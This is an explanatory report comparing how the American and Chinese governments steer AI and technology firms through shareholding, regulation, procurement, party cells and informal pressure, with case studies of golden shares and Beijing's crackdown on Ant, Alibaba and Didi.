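# How the United States and China Control Their AI Firms: Liberal-Market and State-Capitalist Models Compared

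## The two models and their means of control

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and private companies develop most of the technology in both countries. Both governments want to influence what those companies build, whom they sell to and when they release their products. American officials have traditionally relied on laws, contracts and incentives, which companies can challenge in court. Chinese officials can also use state investors and the organisation of the ruling Communist Party. Scholars usually describe the two systems as liberal-market and state-capitalist models of capitalism.

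### The companies and their owners

The leading American developers are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk's xAI. They are frontier AI developers, meaning that they train models at or near the highest current capability. All four remain in private hands, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an opinion essay from mid-2026. "Private" here means owned by investors rather than the state, so it includes Google, whose parent company trades on the stock market. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) puts American firms' AI spending in 2025 at $490 billion.

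China's best-known AI developer is DeepSeek, a private company whose R1 model of January 2025 showed that the gap between the two countries was much narrower than many Americans had assumed. Large technology groups such as Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and Xiaomi also develop AI. The best ownership figures come from *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, by the law scholars Cheng and Lim (2025), which examines the shareholders of 15 companies that the Chinese science ministry named "AI National Champions" between 2017 and 2019. Each company was given a field to lead, such as driverless vehicles for Baidu and medical imaging for Tencent. In December 2024 the state owned on average 6.17% of these companies. Ten of the 15, including Alibaba's cloud business, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and Xiaomi, had no state shareholding. Without Hikvision, a surveillance-camera maker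 that was 41.6% state-owned, the average falls to about 3.6%.

These percentages show that Beijing does not control its technology companies mainly by owning them. They are not direct evidence about DeepSeek or its younger rivals, because the ministry's list is older than the current generation of language-model start-ups.

### Two ideal types

An ideal type is a deliberately simplified description that scholars hold up against real cases. No country has to match it. In the liberal-market model, private investors own the firms and the state steers them mainly by general law, contract and incentive, subject to courts. State capitalism is a market economy in which the state plays a leading part as owner or investor, usually for developmental or commercial ends. (The political scientists Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai prefer "party-state capitalism" for today's China, because they think the party's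 political survival now comes before development.)

Neither model fits AI very well. State capitalism is defined by state ownership and investment, but most of China's National Champions have no state owner. Data & Society (2026), a research institute, describes a US federal government that takes on some of the risk of building data centres, opens foreign markets for American AI infrastructure and buys shares in companies along the AI supply chain. These measures are very different from steering firms through general law. The two models are still useful as reference points, because without them it is hard to say which way a country has moved.

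### Market-driven and state-driven

*Digital Empires* (Bradford, 2024), by Columbia University law professor Anu Bradford, contains the most familiar version of this contrast. It describes a market-driven approach to the digital economy in the United States, a state-driven one in China, and a rights-driven one in the European Union.

According to Bradford, American officials have left technology companies alone because they believed that intervention makes markets work worse and threatens individual liberty. National security was the accepted exception. Chinese leaders, by contrast, have pursued technological dominance and political control together. Bradford describes a kind of bargain in which regulators went easy on private firms while they grew, and the firms in return monitored and controlled their users for the state. When the leadership came to think that the largest firms had grown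 too powerful, regulators used competition law against Alibaba and Tencent.

Bradford argues that when important aims conflict, American officials tend to fall back on their pro-market instincts, while Chinese officials make sure that the government's interests are protected. This claim is specific enough to check against cases, and it does not imply that markets always win in the United States or that the state controls everything in China.

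Bradford's own evidence suggests that the American half of the contrast needs some qualification. The hands-off approach was itself a government project. Her *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire* recounts how Washington kept privacy rules light and antitrust enforcement lenient from the 1990s on, and how three successive presidencies urged foreign governments to leave the internet unregulated too. The national-security exception has also become much bigger. It was modest when the companies in question ran search engines and social networks, but it could cover most of what a frontier AI developer does now that the National Security Agency, according to reports cited by The Cairo Review, uses an Anthropic model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. In a 2025 reply to reviewers of her book, Bradford accepted reviewer Stefania Di Stefano's argument that the Trump administration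 was copying parts of China's state-driven model, and said she had seen the shift coming while writing.

Cheng and Lim object to calling the Chinese model "state-driven" because the label suggests a chain of command, while they find something closer to bargaining. The central government sets goals, but cities and provinces carry them out. Local officials' careers depend partly on growth and technological success, so they compete for companies. Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan a year (about $69 million) to support AI model research and training. Other places offer leniency. In 2022 Wuhan allowed Baidu to run driverless taxis on public roads, although China had no national law on who is liable when such a car causes an accident. Baidu had more than 400 of them there by 2024, the year one collided with a pedestrian. In Shaanxi province, the retailer JD.com began testing drone deliveries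 in 2017 with provincial permission, and the national aviation regulator approved them a year later.

Companies also influence the rules. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, used his seat in the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the country's top advisory body, to lobby for policies that would help driverless cars, in which Baidu had invested heavily. SenseTime, a facial-recognition company, represents its field in the body that writes national AI standards.

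This is good evidence against the chain-of-command picture. It is weaker against Bradford's actual claim, because in nearly all of these examples the company and the officials wanted the same thing. Baidu and Wuhan officials, for instance, both wanted driverless taxis in the city. We can't tell from such cases who gives way when the two sides disagree. Cheng and Lim also observe that firms often fall into line without any instruction, through an "internalized awareness of political expectations". They read this as collaboration, but it is just as consistent with a state that rarely has to give orders because everyone knows what would follow a refusal. Open conflicts between firms and the state are a better test because they show which side gives way.

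### Five means of control

Officials who want to direct a company they do not run have five main ways of doing it.

- Shareholding gives the state a voice inside the company. A subsidiary of the state-owned operator China Mobile agreed to buy 15% of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company (the stake later fell to about 12%). As part of the deal iFlytek set up a committee of its board to advise on long-term strategy, major investments and research priorities, and China Mobile's subsidiary nominates at least one of the directors on it.
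- Regulation covers binding rules and permits, and also decisions not to enforce them. Cheng and Lim count subsidies with policy goals attached under this heading as well. A plain American example is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which used the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950, to make developers of powerful models report their safety-test results to the government.
- Procurement is government purchasing, including the conditions in the contract and the power to exclude a supplier. When a railway police bureau in Shanghai bought a facial-recognition system from the company Yitu, the contract obliged Yitu to hand over the source code for everything custom-made, keep no copies, and return and delete all the data. Exclusion is the harsher tool. On 27 February 2026, as ECAEF's *The battle for AI sovereignty* recounts, the US Secretary of War announced that his department would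 designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets an agency bar a supplier's products.
- Party organisation has no American counterpart. According to Milhaupt and Zheng (2015), in *Beyond Ownership*, the Communist Party's own personnel department appoints and evaluates the top executives of the fifty or so largest state-owned companies. Inside private companies the party relies on party cells, organisations of the employees who are members.
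- Informal pressure is an attempt to change a firm's conduct by request, threat or favour, without a binding legal order. American lawyers call it jawboning. In March 2009 the Obama administration forced out the chief executive of General Motors, Rick Wagoner, by threatening to withhold further bailout money.

In practice officials combine these means of control. One director of Ping An, a large insurer and another of the National Champions, is He Jianfeng, who is both chairman and party secretary of a state investment company that owns 5.29% of Ping An. He also sits on the Ping An committee that advises on strategy and investment. Outsiders cannot tell whether his colleagues listen to him as a shareholder's representative or as a party official. The General Motors case is also mixed, since the threat worked because the company needed public money.

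The Yitu contract bears on a claim several economists have made, that Chinese police contracts make AI firms more innovative by giving them surveillance data they can use to improve their commercial products. If the terms that Cheng and Lim found are typical, firms have no legal right to use the data this way, and the extra patents that follow such contracts may come from government money and from adapting products for a demanding customer. But a contract shows only what the parties agreed to on paper, and Cheng and Lim do not rule out undisclosed data-sharing.

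### Why ownership is a poor measure of control

As Milhaupt and Zheng explain, the size of a state's shareholding is not a reliable measure of its control over a company. Every state holds some control rights over firms in which it owns nothing, through taxation, regulation and subsidy. In China, they argue, the state has less control over state-owned companies, and more over private ones, than its shareholdings suggest.

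The Chinese state can own a company's shares and still have little control over it. A single government agency owns all of the shares in the parent companies of about 115 national business groups, some of which have over a hundred subsidiaries. For years it collected little or nothing in dividends from them. Even after the State Council raised the rates in 2011, the groups paid only 5% to 15% of their profits, compared with 50% to 60% for established industrial firms in the United States. At ZTE, a maker of telecommunications equipment, state entities own 51% of the holding company that is the firm's largest shareholder, but by contract they leave management to the private minority shareholders in exchange for a guaranteed minimum return.

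Conversely, the state can have control with hardly any shares. The figures that Cheng and Lim collected show zero state ownership at Tencent because they describe the listed parent company. But a fund under China's internet regulator has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba. These stakes, known as golden shares, are often just 1% but carry special rights, such as a board seat or a veto over investments and senior appointments. The zero figure for Tencent is therefore accurate but a poor guide to who can block a decision.

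Share ownership is also an incomplete measure of state control over AI firms because governments often most want power over a frontier developer's model. The Cairo Review distinguishes several forms of this power. Custody concerns who holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run it. Access concerns who may test or use the model. Release authority is the power to decide when the public gets it. Underlying all three is the question of who has final authority over permitted uses. A government can acquire any of these powers without buying a share. In 2026, for example, Washington directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, while Anthropic remained a private company.

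Ownership is still relevant, as Milhaupt and Zheng acknowledge. They describe their evidence on state-owned firms as circumstantial, and they were writing in 2015, before newer developers such as DeepSeek existed. A state investor with a board seat may well learn of a plan months before a regulator would, but shareholding records don't show whether anyone acts on the investor's views.

### Four questions to ask of each case

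Comparing the two countries therefore means asking the same questions about individual episodes: what the government wanted, which means of control it used, how quickly and fully the firm complied, and what the firm or the state lost as a result.

General Motors shows how this works in an easy case. The administration wanted a new chief executive. It used informal pressure, with bailout money behind it. The company complied fully, and the immediate cost to it was the loss of its leader. (The government took a 60% stake in June 2009, but that came out of the bankruptcy and was not a price of his departure.)

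Most cases are harder to judge. Officials do not always state their real aim, and different agencies may have different aims. Speed is difficult to measure when a firm acts on what it expects officials to want, because there is no demand to measure from. A firm that seems to obey overnight may have been preparing for months, and the most obedient firm may be one that seems never to have received an order. It is also hard to tell how fully a firm complies, because it can change its public policy without changing its product.

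Losses from state direction tend to appear late and to fall on someone other than the body that gave the direction. SenseTime built much of its business on government contracts for "smart city" systems. Its revenue fell by 10.6% in 2023 as that work shrank and public customers left bills unpaid. The company then turned to generative AI, where its earlier technology was of limited help. Governments bear losses too. Cheng and Lim describe local governments that responded to central directives by building AI industrial parks that duplicated one another and then stood partly empty. Frontier developers might suffer most from losing staff. The Cairo Review argues that a Chinese laboratory under direct state control could lose its best researchers and fall behind, even with privileged access to the state's computing power.

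## Party cells and small state shareholdings in Chinese technology firms

Over the past decade the Chinese authorities have sought a presence inside private companies while leaving the founders in charge, mainly through party cells and golden shares. Scholars discuss both in debating what kind of economy China now has.

### From state capitalism to party-state capitalism

Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai argue for the label "party-state capitalism" in *Party-state capitalism in China* (2021). They place the shift from development to political survival at the end of the 2000s, before Xi Jinping took power in 2012, so they do not attribute it to him alone. Their later article, *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* (2022), traces the shift to leaders who doubted their economic model, grew more anxious after the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and saw threats at home and abroad.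 These leaders came to treat control over companies as a security matter and put it ahead of rapid growth.

An earlier paper by Rithmire (2020) lists three features of the new model: party-state encroachment on markets, the blending of state and private ownership, and politicised dealings with foreign companies. Ordinary state capitalism is a much looser category that includes democracies such as Norway and Brazil, where the state owns large companies, often in oil or banking, and uses them to earn revenue or build an industry.

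Encroachment means that the party-state reaches into companies it does not own. Besides party cells in these companies, it has acquired many small shareholdings, usually below 3%. During the stock-market crash of 2015, state funds bought more than 1.3 trillion yuan of shares between June and September and ended up holding shares in half of all listed companies. The Norwegian state, by contrast, owns about two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, but the governing party has no organisation inside it. Lin and Milhaupt (2021), in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling*, draw a similar contrast with Singapore, whose state holding company, Temasek, probably influenced the design of China's own. Temasek has an openly commercial purpose and is protected from political direction by legal safeguards, including some in the national constitution. Its Chinese counterpart has a party committee and chooses the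 top executives of state-owned groups in consultation with party bodies.

Chinese technology firms are tied to the state by more than share ownership, because private companies also do work that governments do elsewhere. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Alipay and Tencent's WeChat ran the colour-coded health apps that determined who could enter shops, offices and public transport. Alibaba has paid for rural roads and trained local officials in e-commerce. In Norway or Brazil it is usually easier to tell which companies act for the state, because the state owns them.

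Foreign companies have also had to respect political "red lines". In January 2018 Delta Air Lines apologised for listing Taiwan and Tibet as countries on its website, and a month later Mercedes-Benz apologised for quoting the Dalai Lama on Instagram. When the general manager of an American basketball team tweeted support for protesters in Hong Kong in 2019, Chinese state television stopped broadcasting the league's games. State capitalism in the Norwegian or Brazilian sense, in which a government may own an oil company, involves no such political demands.

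The three features are well documented, but the motive is harder to establish. Buying shares in a crash is weak evidence of a fight for political survival, since the United States took 60% of General Motors in 2009. Political interference in business also happens outside China. Brazilian presidents, for example, have dismissed heads of the state-controlled oil company Petrobras in disputes over fuel prices. The demands on foreign firms are better evidence, because an apology from an airline does nothing for economic growth and may put off investors. Even these demands could reflect nationalism as much as fear for the party's survival. Pearson and her co-authors also limit their claim mainly to large companies in strategic fields such as technology and communications. They think small firms that sell at home are less affected.

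### A 1% stake in ByteDance

The best-known golden share is in a subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app, Douyin. On 30 April 2021 the subsidiary, Beijing ByteDance Technology, sold 1% of its shares to WangTouZhongWen (Beijing) Technology. According to BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board of ByteDance unit* (2021), three state bodies own the buyer: a fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet; China Media Group, the party-controlled national broadcaster; and the investment arm of Beijing's city government.

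The buyer paid 2 million yuan (about $309,000), according to company records cited in KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. At that price the whole subsidiary would have been worth about $31 million, although it was the main domestic arm of what the South China Morning Post called China's most valuable technology start-up. Financial return can hardly have been the motive. The purchase gave the state bodies the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, and they chose a government official named Wu Shugang.

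The state bought into a subsidiary that held some of the business licences for Douyin and the news app Toutiao, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in an article carried by NDTV. The official therefore sits on the board of a company that already depends on the authorities for permission to operate. The state did not buy into the group's top holding company, and Euronews (2021) reported that the deal gave it no stake in TikTok. The subsidiary has since changed its name to Beijing Douyin Information Service.

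It is less clear whether Wu also received a right to review or block content. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state groups taking such shares to ask for at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a Financial Times article in the NZ Herald. People's Daily made the first such purchase that year, and its director at a Beijing internet company received a veto over ideological content. The ByteDance deal follows the regulator's advice on the size of the stake and the board seat, so it may well include a content right too, but the government's rights in many of these deals are unclear, according to the same article. If Wu has no veto, the other two directors could presumably outvote him. He would still see the board's papers and hear its plans, which may be more useful to a regulator than a vote.

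The corporate-data company Sayari (2026) repeats media reports that Beijing bought the stake in response to the Trump administration's attempt to force a sale of TikTok's American business. That attempt may have affected the timing, but it can't fully explain the purchase, because Party leaders had been exploring special shares for media and technology companies since 2013, and state investors also bought into a unit of Weibo, a social network that faced no forced sale.

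### Alibaba and Tencent

Stakes in two Alibaba units followed around the start of 2023. A company under the internet regulator's fund bought 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology, whose listed main business is "research and experimentation", according to Inquirer's *China acquires 'golden shares' in two Alibaba units*. People who spoke to the Financial Times said the purchase was meant to tighten control over content on Alibaba's video service, Youku, and its web browser, UCWeb. The unit's new director, Zhou Mo, has the same name as a mid-level official at the regulator. State-owned Zhejiang Media Group also took 1% of a Youku company in Shanghai and appointed a director there, according to Asia Fund Managers. Talks about a stake in one of Tencent's main subsidiaries were still going on at the time, and the regulator's fund has since bought a stake in that subsidiary.

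These purchases came as Beijing was preparing to ease its regulatory campaign against Alibaba and other internet companies. The Standard's *Chinese govt to take golden shares in tech giants Alibaba and Tencent* suggests that the shares could give officials longer-term influence, but says they allow the government to sway company decisions only "in theory". A standing board seat certainly requires fewer resources than a regulatory campaign and doesn't frighten investors in the same way. It may also let officials object to a product before it appears.

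All of the units in these deals run or license media services. In *After Beijing Takes ByteDance Board Seat, Tencent and Alibaba May Be Next*, Oster and Osawa describe the ByteDance stake as part of an effort to oversee all social media and news. A chatbot's answers are also content, so a state-appointed director might take an interest in them. But the stakes are poor evidence that Beijing could use such a director to redirect a company's research or computing power.

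### How a party cell works

Party cells are much more common than golden shares and much older. The party's constitution has provided for them since 1925, and it requires a party organisation in any workplace with at least three full party members. The first Company Law, in force from 1994, applied this to companies. The current version obliges every company, including private and foreign-owned ones, to provide the "necessary conditions" for party activities, which in practice means time, a room and money. A 2014 notice directed companies to pay for the activities out of their management expenses. In 2018 the securities regulator required companies listed in mainland China to set up a party organisation.

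The board of a state-owned company must take major questions to the party organisation before deciding them, but this rule does not apply to private companies. In a private company, party members elect the secretary of the party cell. Party guidance from 2012 made these cells responsible for explaining party policy, recruiting members, building solidarity among employees and settling conflicts of interest. It also called for companies to consult local party leaders on important management decisions, but a cell has no legal power to veto an investment or dismiss a chief executive.

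A cell's influence depends more on who belongs to it. In 58.4% of listed private companies, at least one member of the party organisation is also a director, supervisor or senior manager. When the head of personnel also runs party recruitment, it is hard to tell in which role they recommend someone for promotion.

The number of cells rose quickly after 2012, though some exist mainly on paper. About 6% of private companies had one in 2003, 21% in 2010 and 73% in 2017, when the party counted 1.88 million non-state firms with a cell. By 2020 the share among the 500 largest private companies was 92%. The 73% figure implies a total of only about 2.6 million firms, far fewer than the number of private businesses in China, so the count probably leaves out most of the very small ones.

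More recent totals cover the party as a whole. It had 101.29 million members at the end of 2025, according to Business Today's *China’s CPC Members Grows To 101 Million As Of 2025* (2026), and more than 5.43 million primary-level organisations, 3.4% more than a year earlier. eHangzhou's *CPC membership reaches over 101 million* (2026) explains that these include organisations in villages, neighbourhoods and government departments. The total therefore cannot replace the 2017 figure for private firms, but it does show that the number of party organisations is still growing at a faster rate than membership.

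Interviews at four private companies in Guangdong province in September 2023 show how much the cells differ. CVTE, an electronics manufacturer, had about 1,700 party members among its 6,000 employees. Its party secretary was also its chief strategic resources officer, and the personnel manager sat on the party committee. At NetEase, one of China's largest internet companies, 1,331 of 30,000 employees were party members, and the party secretary was one of twelve vice presidents. At both companies, neither the chief executive nor the directors sat on the party committee. The other two cells did much less. The chief executive of Lion TCR, a small biotechnology firm based in Singapore, said the firm had set up a committee in China on request and that its function was "symbolic". At Haoyuan, a family-owned group that runs a resort, the cell mostly organised study sessions.

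A NetEase executive said that the party organisation had no influence on commercial decisions. Yet around the party congresses of 2017 and 2022, a team guided by the party committee checked the company's news content against the official line and made more than 200 suggestions about news and advertising. Both accounts could be true if the party cares about what NetEase publishes but leaves the rest of the business alone. The interviews are limited evidence, because they cover four firms in a relatively liberal province, and the managers and party secretaries interviewed had good reason to be careful with foreign researchers.

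Statistical studies also link party cells to larger charitable donations, better employee protection and more innovation. These are correlations, and a cell may be a result of a company's success, since successful companies that employ many graduates are likely to have more party members.

### Party clauses in company charters

Lin and Milhaupt found a more systematic way to measure the party's influence. In 2015 the party began to require state-owned companies to write its role into their charters, which set out how a company governs itself. A 2017 template offered ten model provisions. Some are symbolic, such as a reference to the party's constitution. Others give the party a part in decisions, and the strongest of these effectively rank it above the board of directors. A third group provides for people to hold party and company posts at the same time and for the party to supervise staff.

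Because the policy did not apply to private companies, it offered a way to test Milhaupt and Zheng's claim that ownership is a poor guide to control. If ownership determined control, all state-owned companies would adopt the provisions and no private ones would. Lin and Milhaupt checked the charters of listed companies for the years 2015 to 2018. They found that about 10% of the state-owned companies had not adopted any party provisions, although they were supposed to, and nearly 6% of the private companies had adopted some without being asked.

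State-owned companies were less likely to comply if they had large outside shareholders or if several layers of ownership separated them from the government. The private companies that adopted the clauses tended to have politically connected directors or chief executives, and they mostly chose the symbolic clauses. Lin and Milhaupt interpret this as signalling loyalty without giving the party a real role in running the company.

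As Lin and Milhaupt point out, 90% and 6% are not very far from the 100% and 0% that a simple ownership theory predicts. Some of the remaining 10% may also have been late rather than unwilling, because the template appeared less than two years before the period ended. The variation in content is stronger evidence that the state did not simply dictate terms to the companies it owns, since their charters would then look much more alike.

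By 2022, however, almost half of the private companies listed in mainland China had written the party into their charters. This is weaker support for Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai than it first appears, because about 82% of the adopters used only the standard wording of the Company Law, which restates a duty they already had. The other 18%, or roughly 9% of all listed private companies, gave the party further powers. Among adopters, the share that did so was 33% in finance and 27% in real estate, compared with under 8% in commerce. Banks and property developers depend heavily on official licences, credit and land, so they have more reason than retailers to please officials.

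Counting party clauses in company charters can also miss influence that the party has in practice. NetEase, whose shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, told American investors in its 2022 annual report that none of its directors was a party official and that its articles contained no party text. Yet the company had a party committee with 22 branches, and one of its vice presidents was the party secretary.

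### Control and capture

Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai mostly describe the party's influence on companies, while Milhaupt and Zheng describe influence in both directions. In Milhaupt and Zheng's account, Chinese companies of every ownership type can either stay close to the state, by showing that they can deliver what it wants, or keep their distance and risk being marginalised. Those that get close can also win subsidies, protection and favourable rules. They call this capture of the state, a term they use for anything from bribery to an alliance in which a company's fortunes and the government's goals coincide.

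There is good evidence that business can get its way. Several trials of a residential property tax have failed, at least partly because the tax threatened developers and their allies in local government and would have forced officials to declare what they owned. More than fifty private companies founded China Minsheng Investment Group in 2014 with the prime minister's approval. Within five years it had run up tens of billions of dollars of debt, and the central government had to rescue it. The founders had become too important to fail, which is a kind of power over the state even if nobody planned it. Rithmire also accepts that the party's hold over capital has gaps, some caused by its own attempts at control.

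Capture defined this broadly is difficult to tell apart from control. Both theories predict that when a politically connected company adds a party clause to its charter, the party gains a show of loyalty and the company gains some protection. The theories differ about what happens when the two sides' interests diverge. A company that had really captured the state should be able to protect its most valuable plans. Alibaba is an awkward case for Milhaupt and Zheng. They used its powerful backers in 2014 to show how blurred the line between state and private had become, but in 2020 Beijing stopped its affiliate Ant from selling shares to the public.

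Private and state-owned companies still differ greatly in their leaders' formal ties to the party. No private entrepreneur sits on the party's Central Committee, and the party does not formally appoint the heads of private companies. The party can transfer the chairman of a state-owned oil company to another post as a routine personnel matter, but to move the founder of a private technology company, officials have to use regulation, a criminal investigation or informal pressure.

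## Beijing's campaign against Ant, Alibaba and Didi

Between November 2020 and July 2023, Chinese regulators halted what would have been the world's largest share sale, fined three of the country's best-known private companies about $5 billion in total, and told dozens of others to change how they did business. The campaign provides the fullest record of how fast Beijing can make large technology firms comply. The harm it caused is harder to establish, because it overlapped with the pandemic, a property slump and growing conflict with the United States.

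### The halted share sale

Ant runs the payment app Alipay and had built a large lending business on top of it. In October 2020, days before Ant was due to sell about $37 billion of shares, the Alibaba co-founder Jack Ma gave a speech in Shanghai. The speech directly challenged the legitimacy of financial regulation in China, according to HKU Bulletin's *China's Jumpy Take on Tech* (2022). On 3 November the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale, saying that regulatory changes might prevent Ant from meeting the conditions for listing. Ma disappeared from public view for several months.

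The authorities also had an ordinary financial argument. Ant's main business was lending, as an industry participant told AVCJ's *China regulation*, so regulators should treat it like a bank. That position is reasonable regardless of Ma's speech. The timing is harder to defend, because the securities regulator had cleared the sale as recently as October. Officials may not have understood Ant's lending when they approved the sale, one agency may have overruled another, or officials may have understood the lending well enough and acted because of the speech.

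### The antitrust case against Alibaba

The State Administration for Market Regulation, which enforces competition law, raided Alibaba on 24 December 2020. It was investigating how Alibaba kept merchants from selling on rival platforms. Alibaba monitored merchants' activity on those platforms and punished those who broke exclusivity, for instance by making them less visible in search results. The Anti-Monopoly Law prohibits dominant companies from restricting their trading partners in this way without good reason.

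The regulator presented its formal objections on 6 April 2021. Alibaba waived its right to comment, mount a defence or ask for a hearing, according to Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba*. Four days later, the regulator fined the company 18.228 billion yuan ($2.78 billion), or 4% of its 2019 sales in China. The legal maximum was 10% (Oxford Law Blogs, 2021). The case took 107 days from the raid to the fine, while the European Commission needed more than six years to fine Google over its shopping service.

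On the day of the fine, Alibaba published *A Letter to Our Customers and to the Community* (2021), describing itself as "full of gratitude and respect". Its executives said that neither the fine nor the end of exclusivity would harm the business much. Alibaba could afford the fine, and while Ant's future was still undecided, it had more to lose than to gain from a court challenge.

The regulator attached a letter of "administrative guidance" that went well beyond the conduct it had investigated. Alibaba had to improve its handling of complaints, notify the regulator of mergers above the legal threshold, and report on its compliance for three years. Slaughter and May's *Record-breaking antitrust fine* reports that two days after the fine, the central bank and other financial regulators told Ant to correct its payment business. The following day, the market regulator and other agencies summoned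 34 large internet companies, including Tencent, Baidu and Meituan, and gave them a month to correct their practices and pledge publicly to obey the law.

The market regulator used the Anti-Monopoly Law on orders from China's top leadership. The State Anti-Monopoly Bureau opens its annual enforcement report, *中国反垄断执法年度报告（2021）*, by saying that it carried out a decision of the party's Central Committee and the State Council to strengthen antitrust enforcement and prevent the "disorderly expansion of capital". The law supplied the charge and set the maximum fine.

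### The cybersecurity review of Didi

Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021. Within days, the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a cybersecurity review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's apps. This cut the company off from new customers before anyone had established a violation. The review lasted more than a year. On 21 July 2022, the regulator fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and its chief executive and president one million yuan each. By then, Didi had withdrawn its shares from the New York exchange.

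The regulator explained the fine in a question-and-answer statement, translated in Pekingnology's *Cyberspace regulator's Q&A on DiDi's $1.2b fine*. It listed 16 types of violation going back to June 2015, including the collection of 107 million pieces of passengers' facial-recognition data and nearly 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums. The regulator also accused Didi of endangering national security and of pretending to obey officials while evading them. It withheld the details of the security charge, the gravest one, so outsiders cannot check it.

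Didi had arguable legal grounds to contest the fine. Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi's $1.2B Fines* (2022) notes that it exceeded 4% of Didi's annual revenue, close to the 5% ceiling in the Personal Information Protection Law. But that law took effect in November 2021, four months after the review began. The regulator said Didi had kept breaking the rules after that date. A court could have examined this claim and how much of the fine related to earlier conduct. Didi instead announced that it would "sincerely accept this decision and resolutely obey it".

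### The settlement with Ant

The overhaul of Ant, led by the central bank, ended on 7 July 2023. Financial regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries 7.123 billion yuan ($984 million), including confiscated income, for breaking rules on corporate governance, consumer protection and money laundering. They also ordered Ant to close Xianghubao, a scheme in which users shared one another's medical costs, and to compensate its users. Tencent was fined 2.99 billion yuan the same day.

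Hong Kong Free Press' *China's Ant Group fined almost US$1 billion* (2023) quotes the securities regulator as saying platform companies had corrected most of the outstanding problems in their financial businesses and that officials would move to "normalised supervision". Alibaba's shares rose by more than 6% in New York, according to Fortune (2023), evidently because investors valued certainty more than the nearly US$1 billion fine. The state-run Global Times cited experts who said the fines were meant to regulate the industry, not suppress it.

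The campaign's reputation for speed comes mainly from its opening moves. Officials could stop a share sale or remove an app within days, but they took 32 months to decide what kind of company Ant should be.

### What the campaign cost

Project Syndicate's *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More* gives the usual figure for the loss of market value, more than $1 trillion. That is about 200 times the three fines combined, which shows that the fines mattered much less to investors than the fear of what might come next. However, the figure is the total loss, and some of it would have happened without the campaign, because American interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and Washington was threatening to expel Chinese companies from American stock exchanges.

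The best evidence on start-ups comes from Rong, Sokol and colleagues, in *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, which summarises their article in *Management Science*. They studied 168 technology-related industries from 2020 to 2022. They compared the 41 in which the big platforms had been heavily involved before new antitrust guidelines took effect on 7 February 2021 with the other 127. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first, which removes the effect of anything that affected all industries equally. Monthly investments in the 41 industries fell by 22.66% and the number of new firms by 17.37%, relative to the comparison group. Most of the fall in investments was in early-stage funding.

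This largely rules out the pandemic and the general slowdown as explanations, but not events that hit the platforms' industries harder than others, such as new obstacles to listing in New York. Ant's halted share sale and the raid on Alibaba came before the guidelines, and the Didi review came soon after, so the estimate is better read as a measure of the whole campaign than of the guidelines alone. If some investors moved their money from the 41 industries into the 127, the comparison counts that money twice, once as a loss and once as a gain, and so overstates the damage to the economy as a whole.

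Some money probably did move between sectors. MacroPolo (2024) found that China's top 40 venture funds had nearly stopped investing in education, financial technology and gaming, while advanced manufacturing gained.

Other studies point to causes that predate the campaign. *Coming to the Rescue* (Chen, Gong and Li, 2022) found that independent venture funds invested less in the industries most exposed to the trade war with the United States. *The Short-Run Effects of the Cybersecurity Law on Venture Capital Investment* (Liu, Sengstschmid and Dou, 2024) found that the 2016–17 law had already reduced venture capital investment substantially.

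The national totals are even worse, but they are weaker evidence of the campaign's effects. In 2020 China's venture-capital market was one and a half times the size of Europe's. By 2024 it had shrunk to $33 billion, against $51 billion in Europe and $178 billion in the United States, according to Science|Business' *China is turning away from a private-led system*. In 2024 alone, the first full calendar year after "normalised supervision" began, the Chinese market fell by 32%. Lasting distrust may explain part of the decline, but so may weak growth and American restrictions on investment in China.

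### Why regulation swings

Angela Zhang, a law professor, gives the fullest explanation of the campaign in her book *High Wire* (2024). She argues that Chinese regulation moves through cycles of easing and tightening. In an interview in Tech Policy Press' *How China Regulates Tech*, she describes the three features of her "dynamic pyramid" model as hierarchy, volatility and fragility.

Hierarchy means that a few top leaders set the direction and the agencies below them carry it out. The leaders have little time and depend on what others report to them. As long as the leaders favour growth, no agency wants the blame for holding back a successful company, and the companies lobby to keep regulation light. Rivalry between agencies weakens regulation further, and until 2018 three bodies shared responsibility for antitrust.

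In Zhang's model, regulation is volatile. Problems build up until one alarms the leaders, who then signal a change, and every agency hurries to show that it has understood. Courts do little to restrain the agencies. The result is fragile because harsh enforcement damages confidence and growth, which eventually pushes the leaders to relax regulation again. Zhang sees the present leniency towards AI as part of this pattern.

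The campaign fits Zhang's model well. By the regulator's own account, Didi had been breaking the rules for seven years, and in April 2021 several agencies acted within four days of one another. American antitrust policy has also swung between leniency and severity, but over decades, partly because agencies have to win in court. The model's weakness is that it doesn't predict when the next swing will come, because crackdowns start when leaders become alarmed, and outsiders usually learn of that alarm from the crackdown itself.

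### Strength or overshoot

The campaign can be read as a display of state power. None of the three companies publicly resisted. Alibaba gave up exclusivity and soon agreed with its rival Tencent to offer a shopping app inside WeChat. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' summary of Zhang's book, the campaign also steered investors away from consumer businesses and towards technologies that matter in the competition with the United States. If that was Beijing's aim, it made some progress, but American export controls also gave Chinese investors a strong reason to back domestic chipmakers.

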